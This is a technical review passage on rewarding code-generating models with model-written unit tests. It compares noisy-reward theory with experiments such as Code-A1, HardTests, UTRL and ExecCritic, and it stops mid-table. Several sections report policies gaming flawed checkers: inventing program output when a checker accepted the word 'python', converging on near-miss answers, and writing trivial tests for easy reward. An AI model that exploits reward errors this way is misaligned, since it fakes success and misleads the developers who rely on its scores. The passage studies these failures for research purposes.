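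The probabilities also depend on which wrong program is tested. A program with a subtle bug might pass 95% of correct tests. With p_u = 0.69 and p_00 = 0.15, as in the positive case, μ then falls to −0.01. Generated tests that reliably rank correct programs above bad ones can therefore still rank a nearly correct program above a correct one, and nearly correct programs become more common as the policy improves.

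Evidence that using several test writers helps is mixed. When Gureja and colleagues replaced one test writer with three, scores rose by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, fell by 1 point in Python, and barely changed in JavaScript. Different models may also make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine language models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. Those models judged answers directly instead of writing tests, so the figure for test writers could be quite different.

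### Random errors in the reward

Most of the theory of noisy rewards starts from a simpler model, in which the reward for each program flips at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the noise with Youden's index,

J = (share of correct programs accepted) − (share of wrong programs accepted).

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one whose verdicts don't depend on correctness has J = 0. The wrong test in the group of eight accepted none of the three correct programs and two of the five wrong ones, so its J is 0/3 − 2/5 = −0.4. Wang and colleagues' μ is the same quantity for a single generated test. Under their assumptions, a test accepts a correct program with probability p_u and a wrong one with probability p_u·p_01 + (1 − p_u)p_00, and μ is the first probability minus the second.

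In GRPO, the average advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and the group is large. From this, Rad and colleagues derive an equation for the probability p that the policy writes a wrong program. In its simplest form it is

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1. True acceptance must therefore exceed false acceptance for the policy to improve. Above that threshold, the equation implies that noise slows learning without changing where it ends, and at J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps.

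To test how errors in the tests affect learning, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the results of real tests. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
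| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim that noise affects only speed has less support, because the noisy runs were still behind when all the runs stopped at the same point. At J = 0.7, the recovered share was 73%. A developer with a fixed budget would have ended up with a worse model. The theory also predicts a lasting loss when training penalizes drift from the starting model, because the policy then settles where the penalty balances the weakened reward.

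The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this to their long-run convergence rates, but those rates favour the run with no false rejections, which did worse. The early part of training explains the result better. When the policy solves a problem 13% of the time and is trained in groups of eight, the average advantage of correct programs over wrong ones is about 0.75 with the false rejections and 0.60 with the false acceptances. The order reverses once most of the policy's attempts are correct, so false acceptances are not always the worse error.

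*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates from 5% to 50% and found little difference over most of that range. In 21 of the 25 combinations, the average unit-test reward peaked between 0.86 and 0.91. It peaked at 0.78 when both rates were 50%. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, and recording only the peak hides any later decline. The paper warns that its results don't establish that one kind of error is generally preferable to the other.

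### Errors that stay with a problem

Random flips are a poor model of a faulty test, because a test with the wrong expected output rejects the same correct program every time the policy writes it. If training returns to the problem with the same tests, the error pushes the policy in the same direction again, whereas random flips would tend to cancel out. The value of J on each problem therefore matters. A test source with a good average J can still have a negative J on many problems, and the policy learns the wrong behaviour on those.

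In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on the problem or the answer. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, so that the true answer was always known, and put specific errors into the checker. Moderate rates of random error mostly delayed learning. A rule that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark also mostly delayed learning, because the models stopped using the mark and then learned normally.

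Systematic false acceptances were much more harmful. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the policy learned to produce close answers. By about step 50, nearly every answer earned a reward, leaving little to learn from. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". When the accepted word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The policy had begun to write Python code that it could not run and to invent the output.

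The checker's error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. Some error patterns that were very rare at first still led to collapse. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting near misses on only one side of the true answer could cause collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though the error rate was strictly higher. A policy can learn to exploit an error if its answers trigger the error often enough for those answers to be reinforced.

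Errors in generated tests may or may not form a pattern that the model can learn. A wrong expected output for one problem rewards a wrong program for that problem, which the model may be unable to reuse on others. A test writer that consistently treats "between 1 and n" as excluding n would reward the same mistake on many problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment with a similar source of error, where the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. The average drop in score across five benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. A method that corrects for random noise did not help, even when it was given the true error rate.

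Zhang's comparison of small and large test suites measured errors already in a real dataset. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the small suite, every program that passed it failed the large one. In those groups, all the positive advantage went to programs that the large suite rejected, although the audit showed that only about half of such programs were wrong. In most other groups, correct programs shared the reward, which may help explain why the held-out scores hardly differed.

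Zhang also predicted which problems would produce these errors. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs per problem, and Zhang recorded what share of the programs that passed the small suite failed the large one. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false acceptances during training. On the 77 training problems that this check had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

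The same check provides less evidence about how much weak tests harm the trained model. On 47 held-out problems with weak original tests, the policy trained on the large suite scored 1.6 points higher than the one trained on the small suite, compared with 0.03 points higher on the 81 problems where the check had found no weakness. But Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, five problems accounted for 60% of the difference, and the result did not clearly replicate in two other model families.

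## Results when a reference solution checks the generated tests

When every problem has a trusted solution, that solution supplies the expected outputs, and the test writer only has to choose inputs. Wrong programs can still pass if no input exposes their bugs. In four experiments, researchers trained the same policy on reference-checked tests and on an existing dataset's tests. Training on the reference-checked tests usually worked as well or better, but the datasets' tests were often weak, and models had written many of them too.

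### A test writer that attacks the policy's programs

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two models against each other. The policy writes eight programs for a problem. For each program, a test writer that started from the same checkpoint reads the problem and the program and writes eight separate sets of five tests meant to break it. The policy's reward is the share of tests that its program passes. Half of the test writer's reward is for valid tests with correct expected outputs, and the other half is for tests that the program fails.

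A log called the Mistake Book stores the tests that the policy has failed on each problem. A test stays in the log until the policy has passed it as many times as it has failed. When a problem has tests in the log, they determine half of the policy's reward.

Wang, Yan and colleagues use two models because a single model that played both roles and saw the programs could earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests for itself. They also trained a self-play arm, in which one model does play both roles but writes its tests from the problem statement alone. A third arm used the tests that came with the problems, which they call golden tests. All arms trained for 111 steps on 9,688 problems labelled hard in a dataset called KodCode. The policies were Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct models of three sizes. The scores are averages over three Python benchmarks, with 32 programs per problem:

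| Policy | Untrained | Golden tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 leads the golden tests by 0.72, 1.01 and 0.35 points, which gives recovered shares of 114% to 123%. The recovered shares for self-play are 89% to 101%. Wang, Yan and colleagues report one score per arm and don't measure the variation between runs. If their runs varied by the 0.4 to 0.7 points reported in *QLPO*, Code-A1's average lead of 0.69 points would be between 1.2 and 2.1 standard errors. That is weak evidence that Code-A1 is better than the golden tests, but fairly good evidence that it is not much worse.

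The arms differ in more than who wrote the tests. Each Code-A1 program faces up to 40 new tests aimed at that program, and the method has to run and train a second model. The experiment therefore compares the whole method with a fixed set of tests.

### Corrected expected outputs

Before a generated test can affect the policy's reward, the training system runs its input through KodCode's solution. It discards inputs that cause an error or repeat an earlier input. If the test writer predicted the wrong output, the system replaces the prediction with the solution's output and keeps the test. The test writer loses some of its validity reward, but the system scores the policy only on the corrected test.

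The system probably made many such corrections. On a separate test-writing benchmark, only 27% of the tests from the trained 1.5B test writer and 37% of those from the 7B one were correct. The results in the table therefore reflect the test writer's choice of inputs much more than its ability to work out correct outputs.

To isolate the effect of the inputs, Wang, Yan and colleagues also had the 1.5B test writer produce only function calls, while the reference solution supplied every output. The policy scored 56.59, 0.36 points below the full method and 0.36 above training with the golden tests. The test writer's accuracy fell to about 11%, lower than before training, but this had little effect on the policy.

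Two other changes did more harm. The score fell to 55.00 when the test writer could not see the policy's program and to 55.78 without the Mistake Book, both below the golden-test arm's 56.23. If these single runs are representative, corrected inputs alone were not enough to beat the golden tests, and the advantage came from aiming the inputs at the policy's current bugs and retesting its old failures. A reference arm could also give extra weight to tests the policy had failed before, but the experiment has no such arm.

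The self-play arm appears to use the same correction, since the appendix describes running every program on every generated test and then following Code-A1's design for the remaining steps. The nearly equal results for self-play and golden tests are therefore not evidence about label-free tests.

Self-play also trains the policy on a second task, writing tests. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write both programs and tests, but rewarded its programs only with the dataset's tests. They report better results than from training on code alone. Learning to write tests may therefore improve a policy even when the generated tests aren't used to reward its programs.

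### Fixed tests from four sources

In a second experiment, Wang, Yan and colleagues removed the adaptation. Three versions of the 1.5B test writer each produced a fixed set of tests, and a new 1.5B policy trained on each set in the ordinary way:

| Source of the fixed tests | Average score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Golden tests, labelled "human annotation" | 56.23 | – |
| Test writer before any training | 55.40 | 83% |
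| Test writer after supervised fine-tuning | 56.22 | 100% |
| Test writer after Code-A1 training | 56.75 | 110% |

This is closer to a comparison of test sources alone, but Wang, Yan and colleagues don't state whether they corrected the expected outputs here. On the test-writing benchmark, the first two test writers were right only 18% and 16% of the time. If their tests for KodCode were that inaccurate and nobody corrected them, a correct program would fail most of them, and it would be very surprising for training with these tests to come within a point of training with the golden tests. It seems more likely that the outputs were corrected, though the experiment also has no comparison run with random rewards.

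Two of these test writers were also trained partly on the golden tests. The fine-tuning data paired faulty programs with the golden tests for the same problems, and the Code-A1 test writer went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Code-A1 therefore appears to depend on the dataset's tests as well as its solutions.

### The tests called human-annotated

*KodCode* (2025) describes a synthetic dataset of 447,000 problems, in which a model wrote each solution along with unit tests that were then used to check it. *CodeScaler* (2026) adds that the tests had to reach every branch of the solution. According to *SecPI* (2026), the "hard" label that Wang, Yan and colleagues used to select problems is a GPT model's assessment.

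The tests in the golden-test arm were also generated. They were KodCode's fixed set of model-written tests, which agreed with a model-written solution. The other arm used inputs from Code-A1's test writer, with outputs from the same solution. If that solution is based on a misreading of the problem, both arms reward the misreading, and comparing their results won't reveal it. The experiment shows that a small model's targeted inputs can replace KodCode's fixed tests when a solution is available, but not that they can replace human tests.

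Gureja and colleagues compared the verdicts of model-written tests with those of tests that experts had written or corrected. Agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Between junior and senior human testers, kappa was 0.77. The tests came from a different dataset, so the figure doesn't apply directly to KodCode.

There is also direct evidence that KodCode's tests can be a weak reward. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 random KodCode problems, and its average score fell from 57.2 to 56.7. The training reward quickly approached its maximum, which left the policy little to learn from. Removing easy problems and problems with few tests raised the score to 57.7, and replacing the remaining tests with reference-checked ones raised it to 58.8. The golden tests in Code-A1 did better, adding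 2 points at 7B on somewhat different benchmarks, but they are still a fairly weak baseline.

### Inputs that catch slow and subtly wrong programs

The test outputs in HardTests, the dataset that He and colleagues built with HARDTESTGEN, are more trustworthy because they come from human-written contest solutions. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly, then a program that produces random inputs within the problem's limits. If the answer falls into a few categories, such as yes and no, it instead writes a separate generator for each category. Finally, it describes flawed solutions and writes generators for inputs that would make them fail.

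The last method matters most for slow programs. Suppose the task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to the root. A program that walks each path separately is fast on a random tree, which is shallow. But on a tree that is one long chain, which a random generator will almost never produce, the program takes time proportional to the square of the number of nodes and exceeds the time limit.

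A validator program, which GPT-4o also writes, removes inputs that break the problem's rules. He and colleagues then run the human solutions and keep a problem's outputs only if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. About a quarter of the problems need a special function to compare outputs, because more than one output can be right. The whole process costs about $0.23 per problem.

To check the tests, He and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write programs for 1,253 contest problems and obtained official verdicts on them. They compared HardTests with two older datasets, TACO and CodeContests:

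| Tests | Passing programs that are correct | The same, hardest problems | Correct programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 17.8% | 79.0% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 10.8% | 86.0% |
| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 42.4% | 8.0% | 92.3% |
| HardTests, with random and category generators | 64.7% | 47.7% | 92.0% |
| HardTests, all inputs | 79.2% | 55.9% | 91.7% |

The last three rows differ only in their inputs. Trusted outputs kept false rejections low in all three, but with the directly written inputs, 92% of the programs that passed on the hardest problems were wrong. Inputs from generator programs removed many of these false acceptances while rejecting almost no additional correct programs.

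TACO also rejects some correct programs because it compares the printed text exactly. In one problem, the program must divide two numbers, and any answer within 0.001 is acceptable, but TACO rejects a correct program that prints a different number of digits. HardTests has a comparison function for this problem, so it accepts the program. Comparing training runs on the two datasets therefore measures the effect of better output comparison as well as better inputs.

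He and colleagues ran that comparison with Qwen3-4B, using GRPO and the all-tests reward on about 5,000 problems that appear in both datasets. They evaluated the policies on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, in C++:

| Policy | Solved in one attempt (pass@1) | Solved within ten attempts (pass@10) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

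The ten-attempt scores correspond to 59, 60 and 68 problems. The standard error of the gap between the two trained policies would be 3.2 points if they disagreed on 12 problems and 4.2 points if they disagreed on 20. The 7.6-point gap is therefore about two standard errors, before counting any variation between training runs. The one-attempt gain over the untrained model is only about one problem. The recovered share is not useful for one attempt, because training with TACO's tests made the policy slightly worse.

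A supervised experiment in the same paper suggests that this benchmark is noisy. He et al. fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 of its own solutions. The model scored 34.0% in one attempt when all of those solutions had failed HardTests, and 32.8% when they were a random mix of passing and failing ones. It is hard to see why including correct solutions would lower the score, so a difference of a point or so probably means little here. The reinforcement learning scores also come from the best checkpoint in the first 100 steps, chosen by validation reward, which may inflate either arm's score.

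### Other datasets and larger policies

Themis provides more comparisons with TACO's tests. Its method resembles HardTests: a model writes a validator and an input generator for each problem, and a reference solution supplies the outputs. Ye and colleagues then have models of different sizes write faulty programs, and use these to reduce each suite to about 20 tests that still catch most of the faults. They trained four 7B policies. The averages cover LiveCodeBench and the enlarged versions of HumanEval and MBPP:

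| Policy | Untrained | TACO's tests | Themis tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 |

(The paper prints 56.7 for the first Themis average, but the three scores behind it average 53.9.)

All four policies scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher when trained on the Themis tests than on TACO's. The two base models gained about 12 to 13 points with either set of tests, and part of that may be learning to answer in the required format. The results for the two instruction-tuned models are more informative. TACO's tests raised their scores by 2.4 and 0.7 points, and the Themis tests raised them by 4.2 and 2.2.

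The number of tests probably explains some of this, since about 40% of the TACO problems had five tests or fewer, while Themis required at least 16 before the reduction. The two arms may also have used different problems, because data cleaning and failed generation removed some from Themis, and Ye and colleagues don't state whether they removed the same ones from the TACO arm.

Ye and colleagues describe TACO's tests as carefully written by human experts, and conclude that their own tests match or exceed human tests. However, He and colleagues report that language models wrote TACO's inputs, as do Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *CodeContests+*. *TACO* (2023) took many of its problems from existing public datasets, so its tests may have mixed origins. Either way, the comparison is not purely with human-written tests.

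CodeContests+ uses the largest policy of the four experiments, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The original CodeContests tests came mostly from altering existing inputs without regard to the problem's rules. Wang, Liu and colleagues had one model write input generators and another write validators. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million old generated tests passed the validators. On more than 4,000 problems, the old tests rejected at least 90% of the correct human submissions, which made those problems nearly useless for training. This happened partly because some inputs were invalid and partly because CodeContests had no way to accept more than one right answer.

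After training, the policy scored as follows on LiveCodeBench, averaged over 15 attempts per problem:

| Difficulty | Old tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

The choice of training problems favoured the new tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues used the same problems for both sets of tests, but kept only those where the new tests correctly judged at least 90% of correct submissions and at least 90% of wrong ones. The old tests did not have to meet any minimum accuracy. The selection relied on human submissions with known verdicts, which many developers would not have. The paper gives no score for the policy before this training, so we can't tell what fraction of the total gain these leads represent.

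### What generated inputs add

Once the expected outputs can be trusted, better test inputs mainly reduce false acceptances. In these experiments, they raised single-attempt scores modestly, by about 0.4 to 2.6 points over the datasets' own tests. The improvement in the reward was often much larger. For example, the share of correct programs among those that passed was 61% with TACO's tests and 79% with HardTests, but the policy's single-attempt score rose by only 2.5 points. We would expect this if a policy can learn from any tests that favour correct programs on most problems. A small gap in scores can therefore accompany a large difference in how often the tests accept wrong programs.

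A developer who has trusted solutions has little reason to prefer the tests in these older datasets to newly generated ones. How the model produces the inputs still matters, because asking it to list a few inputs gives weak tests. The choice of model matters too. When He and colleagues tried four models as test writers on 500 problems, the share of passing programs that were correct ranged from 77% to 93% at the highest difficulty level.

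None of the four experiments has a reference arm known to use human-written tests. Such an arm is possible because the contest site AtCoder has released official tests for many of its problems, and He and colleagues used them to grade programs. Those tests also seem hard to match. When 60% of them were deleted at random, the share of passing programs that were correct fell by 0.6 points, compared with 5.9 points for the same deletion from HardTests. Training one policy on the official tests and another on reference-checked tests for the same problems would show whether generated inputs are as good as human ones.

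## Results when the test writer was trained on reference material

Checking generated tests with a trusted solution requires one for every training problem. A less demanding approach would be to use reference material only to train a test writer, which then produces tests for problems that have none. Three experiments have compared a policy rewarded with such a writer's tests to one trained on reference tests, and the two policies finished close together each time. In two of the experiments, however, reference material still influenced the reward for the policy trained on generated tests, and in the third the test writer was far better at programming than the policy.

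### A test writer far ahead of the policy

CURE trains one model to write both programs and tests. A program's reward is the number of reference tests it passes. A generated test's reward depends on how well it separates the programs that passed every reference test from those that failed at least one. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way for 50 steps and named the result ReasonFlux-Coder-4B. They then used tests it generated to reward a different policy, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and used labelled tests to reward another copy of that policy. Both runs lasted 150 steps.

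They compared the gains on three measures: how often the policy's programs are correct, how often its own tests are correct, and how often it succeeds when it writes 16 programs and picks the one that passes the most of its own 16 tests. They describe the gains from generated tests as comparable to those from labelled tests on all three.

The test writer had learned from the reference tests of about 4,500 CodeContests problems, although Wang and colleagues present their method as label-free reinforcement learning. This training raised the share of its tests that were correct from 43.6% to 72.2% on CodeContests problems outside the training set. Before the training, it wrote tests no more accurately than the 14B policy, whose tests were correct 43.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues list training without any labelled data as a direction for future work.

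The paper's description of the comparison doesn't specify whether both arms used the same problems, or whether the test writer had already trained on them. If the experiment reused the 4,500 CodeContests problems, the test writer may have trained on many of them with the reference tests available. Its tests for those problems could then be better than its tests for new ones.

The test writer was also much the better programmer. These are the single-attempt scores on five benchmarks for the policy, for the same policy after 350 steps of CURE training with reference tests, and for the model that became the test writer:

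| Benchmark | Policy, untrained | Policy after 350 steps | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 76.3% | 78.5% | 88.4% |
| LiveBench | 36.4% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 33.5% | 40.5% | 74.5% |
| CodeContests | 25.6% | 32.1% | 53.0% |
| CodeForces | 7.3% | 12.1% | 28.8% |

Qwen3-4B has fewer parameters, but it reasons at length before answering. On LiveCodeBench, even the 350-step run closed only about a sixth of the gap between the two models. A 150-step run is therefore very unlikely to show what happens when a policy catches up with its test writer. At that point, many of the policy's remaining mistakes may be on problems that the test writer also gets wrong, and the tests would stop correcting them.

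This limits the practical value of the result, because a developer who has Qwen3-4B could use it to write the programs and would get better ones than this policy produces after training. Generated tests matter most to a developer whose policy is already about as good as any available test writer.

The reward rule probably helped the generated tests too. CURE usually rewards a program according to how many tests it passes. Tests that are 72% accurate could have done much more harm under the all-tests rule, which rewards a program only if it passes every test.

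Wang and colleagues also don't say how close two results must be to count as "comparable." The 350-step run with reference tests gained an average of 6.3 points across the five benchmarks. If the 150-step runs gained less, a difference of one or two points between them would be a substantial part of that gain. The experiment has no control arm with an uninformative reward, but we can rule out better formatting as the explanation for the gain in programming, since only 0.05% of the untrained policy's programs had formatting errors.

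### A test writer and a policy that start as the same model

*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) removes the difference in strength between the test writer and the policy by starting both from Qwen3-4B. Its method, UTRL, trains them in turn on 15,249 problems from TACO, each with a reference solution.

The test writer reads only the problem statement and writes 12 tests. The training system then computes its reward as follows:

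1. It runs the reference solution on the tests and sets aside every test that the solution fails.
2. It runs eight of the policy's programs on the remaining tests. The share of programs that fail at least one of them is the discrimination reward.
3. It divides the number of remaining tests by 12, or by the number of tests written if there are more than 12. This is the validity reward.
4. It adds the two together, with weights of 0.85 and 0.15.

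If the reference solution passes seven of the 12 tests and five of the eight programs fail at least one of those seven, the reward is 0.85 × 5/8 + 0.15 × 7/12 = 0.62. The denominator in the second term is never less than 12. When Lee and colleagues divided by the number of tests written instead, the test writer learned to write just a few trivial tests.

The policy's reward is the share of tests its code passes, again counting only tests that the reference solution passes. Lee and colleagues correctly point out that UTRL needs no ground-truth tests, but it needs a trusted reference solution for every problem, both to train the test writer and to check the tests used to reward the policy. Liang and colleagues also note in their survey that UTRL depends on reference programs.

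Lee and colleagues trained the policy for 330 steps and evaluated it on 945 held-out TACO problems, which have about 200 tests each. They also trained the same starting model on TACO's own tests and on tests from GPT-4o:

| Source of the policy's reward | Problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | about 7% to 8% |
| GPT-4o's tests | under 12% |
| UTRL's tests | 15.3% |
| TACO's tests | 15.9% |

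(The score for the untrained model follows from the improvements that Lee and colleagues report in a separate experiment.)

UTRL's tests recovered about 93% of the gain from TACO's tests, and the remaining gap of 0.6 points is about six problems. If the two policies disagreed on 10% of the problems, the standard error would be 1.0 point and the 90% interval for the gap would run from −1.1 to +2.3 points. That interval includes both no loss and a loss of about a quarter of the gain, and it doesn't account for variation between training runs. The result is still fairly good evidence that UTRL's tests kept most of the benefit of TACO's tests. Both arms used the fraction reward, which makes the comparison cleaner, but the held-out problems come from the same dataset as the reference tests, which may have slightly favoured the reference arm.

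### How much the reference solution contributed

UTRL discards many generated tests because the reference solution fails them. In one measurement, the reference solution passed 57.2% of the generated tests, which would leave about seven of the 12 for each problem. Without this filter, more than 40% of the tests in the policy's reward would have been wrong.

GPT-4o's tests produced a worse policy than the trained test writer's, even though GPT-4o is a much larger model, but filtering may explain some or all of the difference. Lee and colleagues describe the reward in the GPT-4o arm as the pass rate on GPT-4o's tests and mention no filter, so the reference solution may have been used to remove wrong tests only from the trained writer's arm.

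Training the test writer improved its tests. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write 32 programs per problem and selected the one that passed the most generated tests. The selected program was correct 9.8% of the time with tests from the untrained Qwen3-4B, 10.9% with tests from GPT-4o, and 13.8% with tests from the UTRL test writer after its first round of training. Both the training and the filter could therefore have contributed to the better policy. Separating their effects would require one training run with unfiltered tests from UTRL and another with filtered tests from the untrained Qwen3-4B.

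When a test has a wrong output, UTRL's filter discards both the input and the output, whereas Code-A1 corrects the output and keeps the input. The filter is therefore more likely to discard inputs whose answers are hard to work out, and these may be the ones that expose subtle bugs.

Many wrong programs pass the remaining tests. The share of the policy's programs that passed every valid test from the test writer rose by about 25 points during training, from 37.4% to 62.5%, while the share that solved the held-out problems rose by only about 8 points, to 15.3%. If these figures describe similar problems, roughly three quarters of the programs that passed the generated tests after training were still wrong.

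Despite this high rate of false acceptance, the policy scored only 0.6 points below the one trained on TACO's tests. This gap does not show that passing UTRL's tests is good evidence that a program is correct.

The competition between the two models probably contributed less to the policy's score than the method's name suggests. According to the training schedule, the test writer trained for 50 steps, then the policy for 330, then the test writer for another 170 against the improved policy. The policy that scored 15.3% therefore appears to have trained against only the first version of the test writer. The last 170 steps raised the share of programs the test writer caught from 37.5% to 44.7%, and a third round brought no notable improvement. The test writer, which was the same size as the policy, thus recovered less than a third of the earlier drop in that share.

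### Repairing bugs in real repositories

In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to repair bugs in existing software rather than write short contest programs from scratch. The policy receives a bug description and a copy of the repository, explores the code with command-line tools, and submits a patch, a set of changes to the source files. They evaluated the policy on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects.

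Each issue comes with two kinds of official test. *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the buggy code and pass after the developers' fix, so they check that the bug is gone. *Pass-to-pass tests* pass both before and after the fix, so they check that a patch hasn't broken something else. A patch resolves the issue only if it passes every test of both kinds.

In ExecCritic, a separate test writer reads the issue and the buggy code and writes a test for the behaviour requested in the issue. The system keeps the test only if it fails on the buggy code. If the policy's patch fails the test, the policy receives the test's output and can revise the patch up to five times, but it can't see or change the test itself. For one issue from Django, a web framework, the policy's first patch checked an argument's type only when the argument was non-empty. The generated test used an empty list, so the patch failed,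 and the policy corrected the condition after receiving the output.

Both the policy and the test writer started from Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. The test writer first learned to imitate 5,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model, then trained with GRPO for 200 steps. A test earned no reward unless it failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix. A test that did both earned 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, depending on how well it separated correct from incorrect patches among up to eight candidates labeled by the official tests.

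The imitation stage was necessary because an untrained test writer rarely received a reward to learn from. Xu and colleagues had the same difficulty with contest problems. When they rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model only for correct tests that exposed a bug, it received almost no reward for long periods, so they first rewarded any test that agreed with the reference solution.

Before training, the test writer produced a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the fix for 22.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues. This rose to 39.6% after imitation and 62.2% after reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, reached 87.8%. The developers' fix is not used to choose the tests that the policy receives for revision, so wrong tests can reach the policy, unlike in UTRL.

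### The official tests still control the largest rewards

Tao and colleagues trained the policy for 100 steps in two arms. In the reference arm, the test for each issue was one of the official fail-to-pass tests. In the generated-test arm, it was a generated test. The policy received feedback from this test, and its final patch earned a reward from the following table:

| Result for the final patch | Reward |
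|---|---|
| No valid patch | 0 |
| Fails the selected test | 0.1 |
| Passes the selected test but fails the official evaluation | 0.2 |
| Passes both after revision | 1.0 |
| Passes both at the first attempt | 1.5 |

Both arms use the official evaluation, which runs all the official tests. A wrong patch that passes a weak generated test therefore receives a reward of only 0.2, so false acceptances do little damage. False rejections still matter, because a correct patch that fails the generated test receives only 0.1.

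To see how much protection this gives, take eight patches for one issue. Three are correct, two share a misreading of the issue, and three are wrong in other ways. Ignore revisions, and suppose the generated test contains the same misreading. Tao and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but do not divide by the standard deviation, which gives these advantages:

| Source of the reward | Correct patches | Patches with the misreading | Other wrong patches |
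|---|---|---|---|
| Official test and official evaluation | +0.875 | −0.525 | −0.525 |
| Wrong generated test and official evaluation | −0.025 | +0.075 | −0.025 |
| Wrong generated test alone | −0.35 | +1.05 | −0.35 |

The last row is a hypothetical case in which a patch gets a reward of 1.5 for passing the generated test, whether or not the patch is correct. The push towards the misreading is then 14 times as strong as with the official evaluation. If the algorithm did divide by the standard deviation, the advantages in the last two rows would be identical, at +1.73 for the misreading and −0.58 for everything else. The protection therefore depends on the algorithm not dividing by the standard deviation, as well as on the reward table.

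The experiment therefore measures the performance loss from replacing one official test with a generated one while still using all the official tests to judge the result. Training on generated tests alone could cause a much larger loss.

These are the results on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three evaluation runs. For revision, every policy used the same tests, from the trained test writer:

| Training of the policy | First attempt | After revision |
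|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.2% | 64.1% |
| Standard repair training | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| With generated tests | 67.6% | 70.9% |
| With official fail-to-pass tests | 68.3% | 72.6% |

At the first attempt, the generated-test arm trails the reference arm by 0.7 points, and its recovered share is 90%. But standard repair training, which leaves out the test-guided revision, reached 68.7%. Most of the first-attempt gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on the selected test, whether a model or a developer wrote it. That part of the gain presumably comes from the official evaluation, and if so, the small gap between the arms is weak evidence about generated tests.

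After revision, the generated tests trail the official tests by 1.7 points and recover 80% of their gain. If the gain is measured from standard repair training, which scored 70.3%, the recovered share is only 26%, because the official tests added 2.3 points and the generated tests added 0.6.

None of these differences is measured precisely enough to support a firm conclusion. If two policies disagreed on 10% of the 500 issues, the standard error of the gap would be 1.4 points for a single evaluation run and somewhat less for the average of three. Variation between training runs would add to that uncertainty. The 1.7-point gap and the generated tests' 0.6-point advantage over standard training could both easily be due to chance.

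When generated tests guided revisions, they helped the untrained policy only if the test writer had been trained. With tests from the untrained test writer, the policy's score fell from 61.2% to 57.3%. A wrong test can reject a correct patch, and the policy may then change it into an incorrect one. With tests from the trained test writer, the score rose to 64.1%, and with official fail-to-pass tests it rose to 69.4%. The policy received this feedback at evaluation and wasn't trained further, so these figures don't directly show what the same tests would do as a reward. They do make it important to know which model wrote the training tests in the generated-test arm, but Tao and colleagues' description of that comparison doesn't name it.

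### Comparing the three experiments

The experiments differ in how strong the test writer was and in what reference material remained in the policy's reward, and both differences affect how far the results apply.

| | CURE | UTRL | ExecCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
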